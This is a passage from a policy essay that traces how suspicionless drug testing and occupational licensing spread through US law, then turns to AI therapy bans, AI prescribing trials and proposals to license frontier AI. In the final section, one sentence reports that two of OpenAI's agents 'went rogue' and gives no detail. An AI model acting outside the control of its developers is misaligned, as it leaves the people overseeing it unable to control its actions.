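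There is a reasonable case for the Tecumseh tests as a way to protect children. Adults often protect children from themselves in ways they would not accept for each other. The penalties were also mild. After a first positive test, a pupil who got counselling and took a second test could stay in the choir. A second positive meant a 14-day suspension, and only a third led to a long exclusion. Justice Stephen Breyer, who voted with the majority, thought the programme would give teenagers an excuse to turn down a friend's offer of drugs, though he admitted he could not know whether it would work. He also stressed that pupils who objected could give up their activities and remain at school. This is a weak limit on the testing, because universities expect applicants to have taken part in activities outside class.

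### Teachers and technical students

Custody also became a reason to test the adults who look after children. In 1994 the school board of Knox County, Tennessee, which employed about 3,200 teachers, decided to test anyone who applied for or moved to a teaching post. The Sixth Circuit upheld the tests in 1998, according to *A Survey of Federal Cases Involving the Constitutionality of Suspicionless Drug Testing* (1999). The board had no evidence that its teachers had a serious drug problem or that a teacher's inattention had ever contributed to a security incident. The judges considered teachers' position unique, like that of customs officers, because teachers stand in for parents and have great influence over pupils.

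The ruling is easiest to defend for teachers of small children, who can hurt themselves or each other as soon as nobody is watching. For high schools, the judges relied on teachers' duty to notice and report drug use and assaults, and failing in that duty is less like a momentary lapse of attention. They also held that teachers could expect less privacy because the state regulates their profession heavily, even though many of the rules concern qualifications and discipline. The same reasoning could apply to most licensed professions. But the judges emphasised that teachers took only one test, with advance notice. The Sixth Circuit dropped this limit six years later, in 2004, when it allowed random tests for Michigan's prison chaplains and office assistants.

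In 2011 Linn State Technical College in Missouri, which taught at least 28 trades to about 1,200 students, began requiring all new students to take a urine drug test. It charged each of them $50 for the test, which cost the college $28. The idea came from a survey of the college's advisory council. About half of the members replied, and 83 per cent of those supported testing. In *Kittle-Aikeley v. Strong* (2016), Judge Wollman noted that the college did not believe it had a worse drug problem than other colleges, and that none of its 51 accident reports since 2001 gave any sign of student drug use.

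The college argued that it was full of dangerous equipment and that employers would probably test its graduates anyway. The second argument shows how testing can spread without any new danger, because each employer that tests gives colleges another reason to test their students. Wollman replied that a student who uses drugs may well stop before looking for a job, and that protecting adults from harming their own prospects was not a special need.

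In 2015 a divided panel of the Eighth Circuit let the college drug-test every student, partly because judges are not experts on the risks of each course. The full court reheard the case and ruled for the students by nine votes to two, letting the college test students in only five programmes (Associated Press, 2016). One was aviation maintenance, where students work near spinning propellers and steer aircraft along a runway. By contrast, the worst danger the trial judge found in the design drafting programme was that someone might trip on uneven ground during a site visit.

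Wollman counted only the danger to other people, not to the students themselves. Like Judge Rogers in the Job Corps case, which he cited, he examined each group's work separately. He also quoted Scalia's warning from *Vernonia*, because these students were not children in the state's custody. Scalia had written it 21 years earlier, and it had not prevented the testing of choir singers in Tecumseh, but it helped to protect these adult students.

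### Georgia's candidates

In 1990 Georgia began requiring drug tests from candidates for 14 kinds of state office, including governor, judge and member of the legislature. Candidates had to present a certificate showing that they had tested negative for marijuana, cocaine and three other types of drug within the 30 days before they qualified for the ballot. They could give the sample at their own doctor's office, and the laboratory reported the result to them. No other state had such a law. Georgia also passed a law in 1990 requiring tests from all applicants for state jobs, but according to Walsh, a federal judge struck it down within the year.

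Three Libertarian candidates, including Walker Chandler, who was running for lieutenant governor, sued in 1994. They apparently took the tests and appeared on the ballot while the case continued. The Eleventh Circuit ruled against them, though it accepted that Georgia had no record of drug abuse by elected officials. The judges reasoned that voters entrust these officials with their liberty, safety and economic well-being, and that criminals might bribe or blackmail a drug user in high office.

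The U.S. Supreme Court reversed that ruling by eight votes to one in *Chandler v. Miller* (1997). It had never before struck down a compulsory drug-testing programme, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Supreme Court Bars Drug Tests for Political Candidates*. Ginsburg, writing for the majority, accepted how Georgia collected the samples but objected that the state could not point to any "concrete danger". Its lawyer had conceded that the legislature was not responding to any fear or suspicion of drug use by officials, and these officials did not usually do risky work.

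The test was also unlikely to catch anyone, because candidates chose the date themselves and the state's lawyer agreed that all but the most severely addicted could abstain long enough to pass. Ginsburg concluded that Georgia mainly wanted to display its commitment to the struggle against drugs, and that such a need was "symbolic, not 'special'". Her reasoning suggests that a government with a special need, rather than a symbolic one, should be able to name the harm it fears, explain why the people it tests might cause it, and use a test that could find them.

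The customs programme does not do very well by this standard, since it too relied on scheduled tests and was not a response to a documented drug problem. Ginsburg did not overrule *Von Raab*, but she read it narrowly. She called it "[h]ardly a decision opening broad vistas for suspicionless searches" and stressed that organised criminals had unusual access to customs officers, whose supervisors could not watch them as closely as managers can watch office staff. Candidates, by contrast, live under constant scrutiny from rivals and the press. She added that the Court had not relied on the Customs Service's wish to set an example, and that its careful explanations in earlier cases would have been pointless if such a wish were enough. Kennedy, who had written *Von Raab*, joined her opinion.

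Chief Justice William Rehnquist, the only dissenter, thought bribery and blackmail were at least as serious a risk for a governor as for an off-duty customs officer. Colleagues and supervisors watch railway workers too, he argued, but the Court had not treated that as a substitute for testing them. The majority faulted Georgia for giving candidates notice of the test date, but he was sure it would have called random tests too intrusive. In earlier cases, he wrote, a "special need" had meant any purpose other than ordinary law enforcement, but the majority now required an especially important one. He accepted that the law might be silly, but thought the Constitution allows states to pass silly laws.

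Rehnquist was largely right that the majority had changed the legal test. The change made it harder for governments to drug-test adults whose work is safe, but it did not stop all such testing. On the day of the ruling, the D.C. Circuit approved the tests for economists with White House passes. The Los Angeles Times expected the ruling to end a plan by some House Republicans to test everyone who worked on Capitol Hill. Dale reports that a weaker version followed in 1999, when a House committee let members decide whether to test themselves and their staff, and told senior House officials to draw up a plan for the employees they managed.

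A lawyer for the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), a group that campaigns for constitutional rights, told Walsh that the Court would no longer accept testing without a documented and severe drug problem. *Earls* proved the lawyer wrong about five years later. Ginsburg had written that evidence of a drug problem is "not in all cases necessary", and Thomas quoted her words in ruling against the pupils.

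### Pregnant patients and welfare applicants

In *Ferguson v. City of Charleston* (2001), the Court rejected a programme with a better claim to prevent harm than Georgia's. A public hospital in South Carolina had worked with the police on a policy of testing certain pregnant patients for cocaine, and staff used the threat of arrest to push women who tested positive into treatment. The hospital could say it was protecting unborn children, but the majority held that the special needs doctrine did not apply, because the immediate purpose of the tests was to collect evidence for the police. In a passage Wollman quotes, the justices also noted that in *Chandler* they had examined the state's reasons closely instead of taking its word for them.

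This limit concerns what officials do with the results, so it does not depend on how dangerous anyone is. It also helps to explain why courts upheld the school programmes, since neither Vernonia nor Tecumseh passed results to the police. But a government can avoid the limit by keeping results from the police and making something else, such as money, depend on the test.

Several states passed laws requiring drug tests for people who sought or received state support. Louisiana's legislature ordered random tests for anyone who received "anything of economic value" from the state, which, as Dale notes, included contracts and loans. Michigan passed a narrower law that covered welfare applicants. In *Marchwinski v. Howard*, the state defended it by arguing that drug use by parents harms their children. A federal judge blocked the tests in 2000, partly on the slippery-slope ground that the same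 argument would let Michigan test parents whose children received public medical care or went to public schools.

A panel of the Sixth Circuit disagreed with the judge in October 2002, four months after *Earls*, but the full court reheard the case in 2003 and divided evenly, which left her order in place. In November 2002, Dale thought it conceivable that governments might go on to test people renewing a driving licence or getting a hunting permit, though he expected serious constitutional objections. Drivers and hunters can kill someone in a moment, so on grounds of danger they should have been tested well before welfare applicants. Michigan's choice suggests that welfare applicants were an attractive group to test for some reason other than danger to others.

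Florida tried again in 2011 with a law that made all applicants for cash assistance pay for and pass a drug test. Governor Rick Scott had campaigned for the idea the year before, according to the ACLU of Florida (2014), which helped to challenge the law in court. The plaintiff, Luis Lebron, was a Navy veteran and student raising a four-year-old son alone. He refused to take the test, though he said he had never used illegal drugs.

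Florida tested welfare applicants for about two and a half months before a judge stopped it. About 2.6 per cent of them tested positive, while estimates put drug use among all Floridians at over 8 per cent, according to the ACLU of Florida's *Lebron v. Sec'y of the Florida Dep't of Children and Families*. The comparison is rough, because a urine test doesn't detect most drugs a week after someone stops using them, and some drug users may have decided not to apply. Even so, the results gave no reason to think that welfare applicants used drugs more than other people did.

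The Eleventh Circuit, which had once accepted Georgia's tests for candidates, upheld a permanent ban on the Florida programme in December 2014. Writing for the court, Judge Stanley Marcus (2014) found that "[o]n this record" the state had not shown a substantial special need, in a passage quoted in Legal Newsline's *Fla. agency must have suspicion to drug-test applicants, 11th Circuit rules*. That wording may leave room for another state to try again with better figures, but a higher rate of drug use would not by itself show that applicants endanger anyone.

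### Politicians and schoolchildren

The law professor George Dery, in *Are Politicians More Deserving of Privacy Than Schoolchildren*, called the contrast between *Chandler* and *Vernonia* absurd. A school could make a twelve-year-old give a sample near a monitor and send the result to the local superintendent, but Georgia could not ask a candidate for state school superintendent to visit a doctor of the candidate's choice and receive the result in private. Dery, a former prosecutor, also pointed out that governors can call out the National Guard and prosecutors can seek the death penalty. He argued that if customs officers need sound judgment and resistance to bribes, governors and prosecutors do too. The Georgia law also covered judges, and he wondered whether the justices had been uneasy about testing people in their own profession.

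Dery thought that the Court had reached the right result in *Chandler* by distorting its own method. He compared the Court to someone trying to brake on a slippery slope, and would have preferred a return to warrants and individual suspicion. His comparison of candidates with customs officers is persuasive for officers who intercept drugs, because the main fear was that they would be bribed. It is weaker for armed officers and train drivers, because a governor's bad decision usually passes through many other officials before anyone is hurt, and they may have time to stop it.

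Cases decided after Dery's 1998 article also count against the idea that the Court was simply looking after politicians. Judges later used *Chandler* to protect welfare applicants in Florida and trainee draughtsmen in Missouri, who had little political influence. The charge of unequal treatment is stronger for schoolchildren, especially after *Earls*, in which Thomas let a school test its choir on evidence that would probably not have been enough to test adults in equally safe activities.

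Danger and custody mostly explain which programmes survived in court. Courts mostly accepted tests for adults whose mistakes could physically hurt somebody, and for children in the government's care. The main exceptions are the tests aimed at disloyalty or blackmail, such as those for drug-interdiction officers and people with security clearances. Evidence doesn't explain the rulings, because Knox County had no evidence of drug use among its teachers and won, whereas Florida had real test results and lost. Choice doesn't explain them either, because courts upheld tests for pupils who chose to join a choir but not for people who chose to run for governor.

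For adults this is a principled line, even if courts have not always kept to it. The school cases rest on a separate principle. Of all the extensions so far, *Earls* is the clearest slide away from safety testing, because singers do not pose the danger that justified testing train crews. The demand for school testing came from local officials worried about drugs, but the earlier rulings made the testing easier to defend. When Thomas excused Tecumseh from proving a serious drug problem, he cited *Von Raab*, where the Customs Service had not proved one either. Scalia had objected to that concession in 1989, but he voted with Thomas in 2002.

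## Occupational licensing in the United States

Railway unions fought drug testing in court, but many workers have lobbied for occupational licences, which are legally required to do certain jobs for pay. About one in five American workers holds one. For hundreds of occupations, economists have traced when each state began requiring a licence, and these records are the largest body of data on whether licensing spreads.

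### The case for licensing doctors

In 1882 West Virginia made it a crime to practise medicine without a certificate from the state board of health. Doctors could get one with a diploma from a "reputable" medical college, with ten years' practice in the state before March 1881, or by passing an examination. A doctor named Dent had practised in Newburg only since 1876, so he offered a diploma from the American Medical Eclectic College of Cincinnati. The board members decided the college was not reputable. Dent kept practising, and a court fined him $50.

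Dent lost his appeal to the U.S. Supreme Court in *Dent v. West Virginia* (1889). Justice Stephen Field reasoned that everyone may need a doctor but "comparatively few can judge" a doctor's learning and skill, so patients have to rely on the licence. This differs from the reason for testing train crews, because the person at risk is mainly the customer, who chose the doctor but could not tell a good one from a bad one. Bad doctors can also endanger other people, for example by missing an infectious disease, but Field did not need that argument. His reason applies to many more occupations than danger to bystanders does, since few people can judge their accountant's training either.

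But Field wrote that a state's requirements must relate to the profession and that people must be able to meet them through reasonable study. The U.S. Supreme Court had earlier struck down a Missouri oath that made priests, teachers and lawyers swear to their past conduct and sympathies, much of which had nothing to do with their fitness for the work. Field's rule restricts what a state may require of doctors, but it doesn't settle which other occupations a state may license. He also expected the requirements for doctors to grow as medicine advanced.

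The Heritage Foundation's *A Brief History of Occupational Licensing* lists barbers, horseshoers, ferry operators and boarding-house keepers among those whom states and localities licensed in the 19th century, so licensing did not simply begin with doctors and spread outwards. Many early licences were weak, however. Before states set up medical boards, a doctor without a licence could still practise but could not sue patients for unpaid fees. Modern licensing, in which a government board enforces minimum qualifications, did begin largely with medicine and law.

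### Counting licensed workers

*Analyzing the Extent and Influence of Occupational Licensing on the Labor Market* (Kleiner and Krueger, 2009) estimates that less than 5 per cent of American workers were in state-licensed occupations in the early 1950s, almost 18 per cent by the 1980s and at least 20 per cent by 2000. These figures come from matching lists of state-licensed occupations to employment data. They omit city, county and federal licences, but include people who work in a licensed occupation without having the licence.

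To avoid these problems, the two economists commissioned a telephone survey in 2008, and 29 per cent of workers said their job required a government licence. A Gallup survey in 2006, reported in *The Prevalence and Effects of Occupational Licensing*, had produced the same figure. The Bureau of Labor Statistics added questions about licences to its monthly household survey in 2015, and its *Certification and licensing status of the employed by occupation, 2025 annual averages* puts the share lower, at 21.6 per cent, or about 35.3 million people.

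| Method | Period | Share of workers |
|---|---|---|
| State lists matched to employment (Kleiner and Krueger) | Early 1950s | Under 5% |
| The same | 1980s | Almost 18% |
| The same | 2000 | At least 20% |
| Telephone survey about what the job requires (Kleiner and Krueger) | 2008 | 29% |
| Household survey about licences people hold (Bureau of Labor Statistics) | 2025 | 21.6% |

The drop of a quarter after 2008 in the last column may not reflect a real decline in licensing, because the two surveys measured different things. The telephone survey asked whether the job required a licence, while the official one counts people who hold a licence, including some who may not need it for their current job. That should make the official figure higher, if anything, so the gap probably has more to do with the wording of the questions and with who answered. Only 17.9 per cent of eligible people responded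 to the telephone survey. Kleiner and Krueger doubted that this distorted the result much, because the screening questions that put many households off did not mention licensing.

Cramer and Nunn (2025) report in *What new data tell us about the growth of occupational licensure* that the share of workers with a licence has stayed at roughly 22 per cent in the official series since 2016. It varies greatly between fields. In 2025, 71 per cent of healthcare practitioners and technicians held a licence, compared with about 7 per cent of food workers and 6 per cent of people in computing and mathematics.

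### New laws and changing jobs

The share of workers who are licensed can grow even if no state passes a new law. If a state starts to license electricians, who make up 0.5 per cent of its workers, the share rises by half a percentage point. If nurses, who are already licensed, grow from 2 to 3 per cent of the workforce, the share rises by one percentage point, although no new occupation has been licensed. Only growth that comes from licensing new occupations supports the slippery-slope objection.

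Carollo, Hicks and colleagues (2025), in *The Origins and Evolution of Occupational Licensing in the United States*, used the dates of licensing laws for more than 250 occupations to separate growth in licensing due to new laws from growth due to rising employment in licensed occupations. Before 1950, almost all the growth came from new laws. Between 1950 and 1990, the two contributed about equally, and in the past 20 years most of the increase has come from employment. They estimate that licensing laws covered 6 per cent of workers in 1950 and cover 23 per cent now, and that the share would have reached 12 per cent if states had stopped passing such laws in 1950. About two-thirds of the increase therefore came from licences introduced after 1950, though many of the occupations did not exist before then.

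The newly licensed jobs also became less risky for a time. Carollo and colleagues scored occupations on how much damage a mistake can do and how often and how freely workers make decisions. States licensed the high-scoring occupations first, including doctors, pharmacists and lawyers. Between 1900 and 1950 they moved on to safer work, such as hairdressing and manicuring, and by 1950 the average newly licensed occupation was no riskier than a typical job. After 1950 the average risk of newly licensed occupations rose again, and it had levelled off by the 1980s. The slide towards safer work therefore stopped before states had licensed every occupation. Among occupations that appeared at about the same time, states still tended to license the riskier ones first.

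These scores measure danger only roughly, because they come from written descriptions of job tasks and a serious mistake may harm an employer or a customer rather than a bystander. Even so, danger does not easily explain why every state licenses barbers and cosmetologists, whose work scores below average for both risk and complexity.

States can also choose milder rules. Registration requires workers to give their names and qualifications to an agency. State certification lets anyone do the work but reserves a title for people who pass a test. States eventually replaced more than half of these milder rules with licences. Cramer and Nunn's comparison with unregulated occupations is a better test of whether the milder rules made licences more likely. Between 1950 and 2020, a certified occupation had a 3.6 per cent chance of becoming licensed in any given year. A registered occupation had a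 1.1 per cent chance, which was lower than for an occupation with no regulation at all. Certification may therefore lead towards licensing, while registration may satisfy the demand for regulation. Alternatively, well-organised occupations may win certification first and a licence later, without one causing the other.

### Who asks for a licence

Workers gain when a licence keeps competitors out of their occupation, and they often campaign for one. Their professional associations raise money from members, lobby the chairs of legislative committees and send volunteers to election campaigns. Customers may pay slightly more as a result, but few will notice or organise against it. Carollo and colleagues studied nine occupations, including nurses, accountants and estate agents, and found that the chance of regulation in a state rose by 20 percentage points within five years of an association's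 founding there. Some associations may have formed because a law was already likely, but the timing suggests organising made a large difference. In a 2026 revision of their paper, Carollo and colleagues also found that an influx of immigrant competitors into an occupation made regulation more likely.

Associations usually argue for licences on grounds of safety or honesty. Supporters of licensing private investigators in Colorado said it would keep out "charlatans, liars, cheats and criminals". When Alabama brought back its barbers' licence in 2013, the bill's sponsor said there was a duty to make the service safe and sanitary. The law required 1,000 hours at barber school, which seems more than hygiene training would need. It also exempted everyone already working as a barber, which is odd if hygiene was the main concern. West Virginia had exempted established doctors in much the same way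 in 1882.

Self-interest can also lead an occupation to oppose a new licence for another. The Medical Society of Virginia opposed licensing naturopaths, who treat patients with natural therapies, arguing that it would confuse the public about their training. Thornton and Timmons (2015), in *The de-licensing of occupations in the United States*, suggest that doctors also had an economic reason, because a licence would have raised a rival group's status. Alabama's cosmetologists, by contrast, supported licences for barbers. Customers treat the two services as near substitutes, so cosmetologists could gain if barbers became scarcer.

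Volokh's mechanisms apply to occupational licensing too, since states copy their neighbours and may take an existing law as evidence that licensing makes sense. But the licensed group's own interest in having fewer competitors, which was largely missing from the drug-testing cases, explains much of the spread more simply. Interior designers can see that advantage without a precedent from medicine, although the precedent may help their association persuade a legislature.

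### Wages, prices and deaths

A licence might still be worth having if it makes the work better or safer. In *A Welfare Analysis of Occupational Licensing in U.S. States*, Kleiner and Soltas (2022) compared similar workers in states that license an occupation and states that do not. Minnesota, for example, licenses dental assistants and Wisconsin does not. The economists allowed for general differences between states and between occupations, and assumed that the remaining differences in licensing were arbitrary. They estimated that licensing an occupation raises wages by 15 per cent and hours per worker by 3 per cent, but cuts employment by 29 per cent.

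They also estimated that licensing reduces the total value that workers and customers get from an occupation by about 12 per cent. Customers seem to value licensed workers more, and their greater willingness to pay offsets about 80 per cent of the rise in prices. Workers bear most of the loss, because higher wages cover only about 60 per cent of the cost of the required training. The estimate applies to occupations that some states license and others do not. For occupations that every state licenses, such as medicine, the results suggest that licensing may do more good than harm, though this is an extrapolation.

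The study leaves out harm to third parties. Kleiner and Soltas acknowledge that a building site can endanger passers-by, whose safety the customer may not pay for, and that this could justify a licence. Their result is good evidence against licensing these occupations to protect customers, but much weaker evidence against licensing crane operators to protect passers-by.

Another study used records from an online platform where Americans hire people for home repairs. It covered more than a million service requests from 2015, according to JLC's *Research*. *Consumer Protection in an Online World* (Farronato, Fradkin and colleagues, 2024) found that customers paid more attention to reviews than to whether the platform had verified a worker's licence. An earlier version reported that stricter licensing was associated with higher prices and less competition, but not with greater customer satisfaction.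 Reviews may therefore serve some of the purposes that Field thought only a licence could serve. But they can miss dangers that appear later, as when a customer gives five stars to an electrician whose bad wiring starts a fire two years afterwards.

The best evidence that licensing has benefits comes from midwifery. States and cities introduced midwifery laws at different times between 1900 and 1940, and *Occupational Licensing and Maternal Health* (Anderson, Brown and colleagues, 2020) compares death rates as the rules changed. Requiring midwives to have a licence cut maternal deaths by 7 to 8 per cent and may have modestly reduced infant deaths. This shows that a safety licence can save lives, but childbirth was far more dangerous then and mothers had few ways to check a midwife's skill, so the result is no guide to what licensing florists would achieve.

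### Why licences rarely disappear

Thornton and Timmons found only eight cases in 40 years in which a state stopped licensing an occupation. Alabama dropped its licences for barbers and interior designers, Virginia for naturopaths, and Minnesota and Wisconsin for watchmakers. Colorado stopped licensing funeral directors, private investigators and egg candlers, who hold eggs up to a light to check their quality. Some of these occupations had almost vanished, with four licensed naturopaths left in Virginia and fewer than 100 watchmakers in Minnesota. In four of the eight cases, people soon tried to bring the licence back.

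Cramer and Nunn calculate that a licensed occupation had a 99.9 per cent chance of staying licensed from one year to the next. At that rate, it would have about a 3 per cent chance of losing its licence over 30 years. Even at the lowest rate they report, an unlicensed occupation would have about a 28 per cent chance of becoming licensed in that time. An association can therefore fail many times to get a licensing law passed, and a single success will still probably give it a lasting one.

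Money explains part of this. Licence fees usually cover a licensing board's costs and sometimes leave a surplus, so a legislature saves little by closing the board. Thornton and Timmons also describe the economist William White's observation that when a new licensing law exempts existing workers, their wages may rise only slowly, as some retire and fewer people replace them. But if the state repeals the licence, newcomers can enter at once and wages may fall quickly. Workers therefore have more reason to fight a repeal than they had to seek the licence.

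Colorado's funeral directors are a harder case for critics of licensing. The state repealed their licence in the early 1980s, and its own reviewers repeatedly advised against bringing it back. Several funeral homes were then caught disposing of bodies improperly. The Colorado General Assembly responded with *Regulate Mortuary Science Occupations* (2024), which requires funeral directors, embalmers and crematory workers to hold a licence. The requirement takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to The Colorado Sun's *Can funeral directors operate without licenses in Colorado* (2025). The scandals gave the state a reason to act that had nothing to do with funeral directors' wages. It is less clear whether licensing these workers would have prevented the scandals, since The Colorado Sun also notes that the funeral homes themselves had needed licences since 2009.

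### What courts will accept

Courts have restrained occupational licensing much less than they have restrained drug testing. In *Williamson v. Lee Optical* (1955), the Supreme Court considered an Oklahoma law that stopped opticians from fitting old lenses into new frames without a prescription from an optometrist or eye doctor. Justice William O. Douglas admitted that the requirement might often be needless and wasteful, but he upheld it because the legislature might have thought that prescriptions were necessary often enough to justify it. He also wrote that reform may take one step at a time, an idea that a New Jersey judge later used to defend drug tests for prison staff.

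Under this standard, a state doesn't have to show that its licence prevents harm, and a judge may uphold the licence for a reason the legislature never gave. Georgia would have won its case over drug tests for political candidates under the same standard. The standards differ because the Constitution specifically protects people from unreasonable searches but has no specific provision protecting a right to fit spectacles.

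A few challengers have won. States licensed barbers first and cosmetologists from the 1920s, and the two trades' training requirements had largely converged by the 1950s. Later, some state boards required a cosmetology licence for people who only braided hair, although most cosmetology schools did not teach braiding. This looks like the chain of resemblances that Rizzo and Whitman describe, in which a rule for barbers eventually covers people who don't cut hair. In 2012 a federal judge in Utah ruled that 2,000 hours of largely irrelevant training was an irrational condition for braiding hair, and the legislature exempted braiders the next year. Judges in effect enforced Field's old limit that the requirement must relate to the work.

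In 2013, a federal appeals court ruled against Louisiana in a similar case, after the state's funeral board had ordered monks near New Orleans to stop selling wooden caskets because they were not funeral directors. A federal court had earlier refused to strike down a similar law in Oklahoma. Rulings like the one in Louisiana narrowed the range of work that required a licence but did not abolish the licence.

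### Reviews, expiry dates and competition law

Some states require a sunrise review before they create a licence, in which officials ask whether the unlicensed work has caused harm and whether a milder rule would be enough. The Institute for Justice's *Too Many Licenses* covers 494 such reviews in 15 states between 1985 and 2017. Occupational and professional associations prompted at least 83 per cent of them, and consumer advocates 4 per cent. Reviewers declined to recommend a licence about 80 per cent of the time. Even for health-related occupations, where it is easier to argue that the work is dangerous, they declined in 75 per cent of cases.

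Legislatures often took the advice. Of the 273 licences that reviewers declined to recommend, legislatures had not introduced 189. They introduced the other 84, on average eight years after the review. Some associations asked for a review in the same state as many as five times. Reviews may therefore be better at delaying licences than preventing them. The institute, which sues states over licensing rules, says more research is needed on whether states with reviews do better than states without them. States that adopt reviews may already be more sceptical of licensing, and practice varies widely. Colorado's reviewers recommended a new licence in 8 per cent of cases and Arizona's in 61 per cent.

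Sunset laws set a date on which a licensing board expires unless the legislature renews it. About 36 states have passed such laws since the 1970s, but roughly half later repealed or suspended them. Reviewers seldom recommend ending a licence, and when they do, legislatures usually ignore them. Hawaii's auditor recommended at least three times that the state stop regulating barbers and beauty workers, and the legislature refused each time. Maryland's reviewers gave the same advice about foresters in 1982, 1992 and 2012. Colorado did use sunset reviews to end the licences of funeral directors and egg candlers, but two successes are few for laws passed in so many states.

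Competition law places a different restraint on boards that try to extend their own authority. Practising dentists held most of the seats on North Carolina's dental board. When beauty salons and other shops began whitening teeth at lower prices, the board sent letters ordering them to stop. Few of the dentists who had complained warned of harm to customers, and most were mainly concerned about the low prices. In *North Carolina State Board of Dental Examiners v. Federal Trade Commission* (2015), the Supreme Court ruled 6–3 that a board controlled by people who work in the trade is immune from federal competition law only if the state actively supervises it.

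The ruling makes it riskier for a board to extend an old licensing requirement to a new competitor. But a legislature can still pass a law that reserves teeth whitening for dentists, or appoint an official to approve the board's decisions. Cramer and Nunn report that new licensing slowed in the 2010s, but their policy data end in 2020 and do not isolate the ruling's effect. States may also have had fewer obvious occupations left to license.

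### Software in licensed work

An existing licence can exclude software as well as people, because it reserves certain work for those who hold it. In August 2025 Illinois prohibited companies from offering therapy to the public, including AI therapy, unless a licensed professional conducts it. Therapists may use AI for administrative work, but may not let it make treatment decisions on its own or conduct therapy with their clients. Each violation can bring a fine of up to $10,000. Nevada passed a similar ban that year.

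Field's argument for licensing doctors applies quite well here, since a distressed person is badly placed to judge a chatbot's advice. Therapists also have the usual incentive to support the law, since they gain if it keeps out a cheap competitor, and the Illinois branch of the National Association of Social Workers supported the ban. The law exempts religious counselling and peer support, so not everyone who talks to someone in distress needs a licence. Earlier studies of licensing would lead us to expect the ban to leave some people without help, and that harm has to be weighed against the law's benefits.

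Utah permits mental-health chatbots with conditions. A 2025 law requires the chatbots to disclose that they are not human and restricts what companies may do with users' health information. The law also gives companies some legal protection if they file a safety policy with the state and involve licensed therapists in developing the product. This is closer to registration than to a licence, since a company does not have to pass an examination before offering a chatbot.

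Some proposals for AI prescribing look more like a licence for the software itself. The Healthy Technology Act, a bill introduced in Congress in January 2025, would let an AI system qualify as a prescriber if the state authorised it and the Food and Drug Administration had cleared or approved it. In January 2026 Utah announced a trial in which a system from the company Doctronic renews routine prescriptions for people with chronic conditions. Doctors check the first 250 renewals in each class of medicine, and after that the system handles the class alone. The trial excludes some riskier drugs, including addictive painkillers.

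Utah's permission is much narrower than a doctor's. West Virginia's certificate allowed Dent's qualified rivals to practise medicine "in all its departments", whereas Utah's trial covers one task and a list of drugs. A narrow permission makes it easier to test for the relevant danger, because officials can compare the system's renewals with those that doctors would have made. It also means the company will need new approval each time it wants the system to do more, and the state can ask for new evidence before agreeing.

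## Proposals to license advanced AI and the objection that licensing would spread

A licence for a frontier model can't be as narrow as Utah's permission to renew prescriptions, because people use the same model to write code, plan holidays and study viruses, and no regulator can list every use in advance. Most proposals therefore rely on capability-gated licensing, which requires permission to build or release an AI system once it reaches a set level of ability, or a proxy for it. The usual proxy is a compute threshold, a legal cutoff based on the number of calculations (FLOP) used to train the model.

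### Altman's agency

In May 2023 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, asked a US Senate subcommittee for "a new agency that licenses any effort above a certain scale of capabilities". The agency would enforce safety standards and could take licences away. Tom Wheeler, a former head of the US communications regulator, recounts the proposal in Brookings' *Licensing AI is not the answer—but it contains the answers* (2024). Altman's wording left open what the agency would measure and where it would set the threshold.

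He knew that such a rule might spread. In *Governance of superintelligence*, also from 2023, he and his OpenAI colleagues Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever warned against "applying similar standards to technology far below this bar", a passage quoted by The Decoder. They also thought that stopping the creation of superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) would take "something like a global surveillance regime".

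Altman's position has since changed several times. In May 2025 he told senators that requiring government approval before models are released would be "disastrous", according to Tech Brew's *Sam Altman changes his tune in the Senate* (2025). In June 2026 OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) called for mandatory federal evaluation of the most capable models before release, but the evaluators would have no power "to approve or block deployments". If they missed a deadline, the developer could release the model anyway. The next month, after two of OpenAI's agents went rogue, Semafor's *Altman says he supports AI regulation* (2026) reported that he supported legislation to slow AI development.

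In November 2026 he and Brockman proposed limits on how far AI may surpass human abilities. According to Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026), developers would have to show adequate safeguards before building more powerful systems, and the first threshold would depend on whether they could reliably monitor a model's behaviour. This resembles a licence in structure, but it is a proposal for common standards among developers, and the limits could move as safeguards improve. Because the best-known advocate of an AI licence has changed his position this often, his 2023 assurance about where licensing should stop does little to limit it.

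### Licences for training and for release

*Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) gives a more detailed proposal. Its 24 contributors included staff of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft, though not all of them endorsed every claim. The paper covers general-purpose models that could, for example, help a non-expert make a new biological weapon. A developer would need a government licence to release such a model widely, and would get it by meeting safety standards, much as a drug company has to test a medicine before selling it. The paper does not settle which agency should issue the licence.

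They also considered requiring a licence to train a model, because thieves can steal a model before its release and a company may use it internally without selling it. A regulator could then refuse permission to a developer with poor security. Control at this stage has precedents, since experimental aircraft need special certificates and US laboratories must register before handling certain dangerous pathogens.

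Anderljung and colleagues thought licensing was justified only for the highest-risk activities, where evidence pointed to large-scale harm and other regulation looked inadequate. They thought it might be excessive for the systems of 2023. But their definition covered models that *could* have dangerous abilities, as well as those that do, because nobody can reliably predict which abilities will appear in training. This resembles suspicionless drug testing, since a developer would have to prove that a model was safe before anyone had found a fault in it.

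### A draft bill that became narrower

The Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group in Washington, launched in 2023 with a plan for a federal authority that would monitor hardware and license frontier AI development. Its director, Thomas Larsen, said the plan defined frontier AI broadly to give the authority power over any model that might be catastrophically risky. The group set the threshold just above Llama 2, then the best model that anyone could download, which scored 68.9 per cent on MMLU, a standard exam-style benchmark. Larsen saw little point in controlling weaker models, since people could use Llama 2 instead, and said the threshold could rise as better open models came out.

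Critics replied that hobbyists had already made thousands of variants of Llama 2, some of which scored above 70 per cent and were plainly harmless. The group dropped a criterion based on the amount of training data. It also promised to exempt existing open models, to exempt harmless models quickly, and to create a lower tier whose developers would only have to report. These concessions would have reduced the burden, but the authority would still have had legal power over many models it did not intend to restrict. That would make the next step easier, in the way Volokh describes, because a later official could restrict those models without a new law.

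The group's bill of April 2024, which the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz went through clause by clause in *RTFB*, sorted models into four tiers. Initially, developers could train a model with less than 10^24 FLOP without restriction. Above that threshold, they would have to register their plans and test the model monthly, and to stop and report it if it scored 80 per cent on any of the chosen benchmarks. Models of "high concern" needed separate permits for the hardware, the training, possession of the weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and deployment. A panel of three officials would decide each application. The agency would define the top tier later, and Mowshowitz concluded from the draft criteria that almost nothing in it could get permission. He also thought that no developer could publish a model's weights and still meet the high-concern criteria, because anyone who downloads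 the weights can remove the safeguards.

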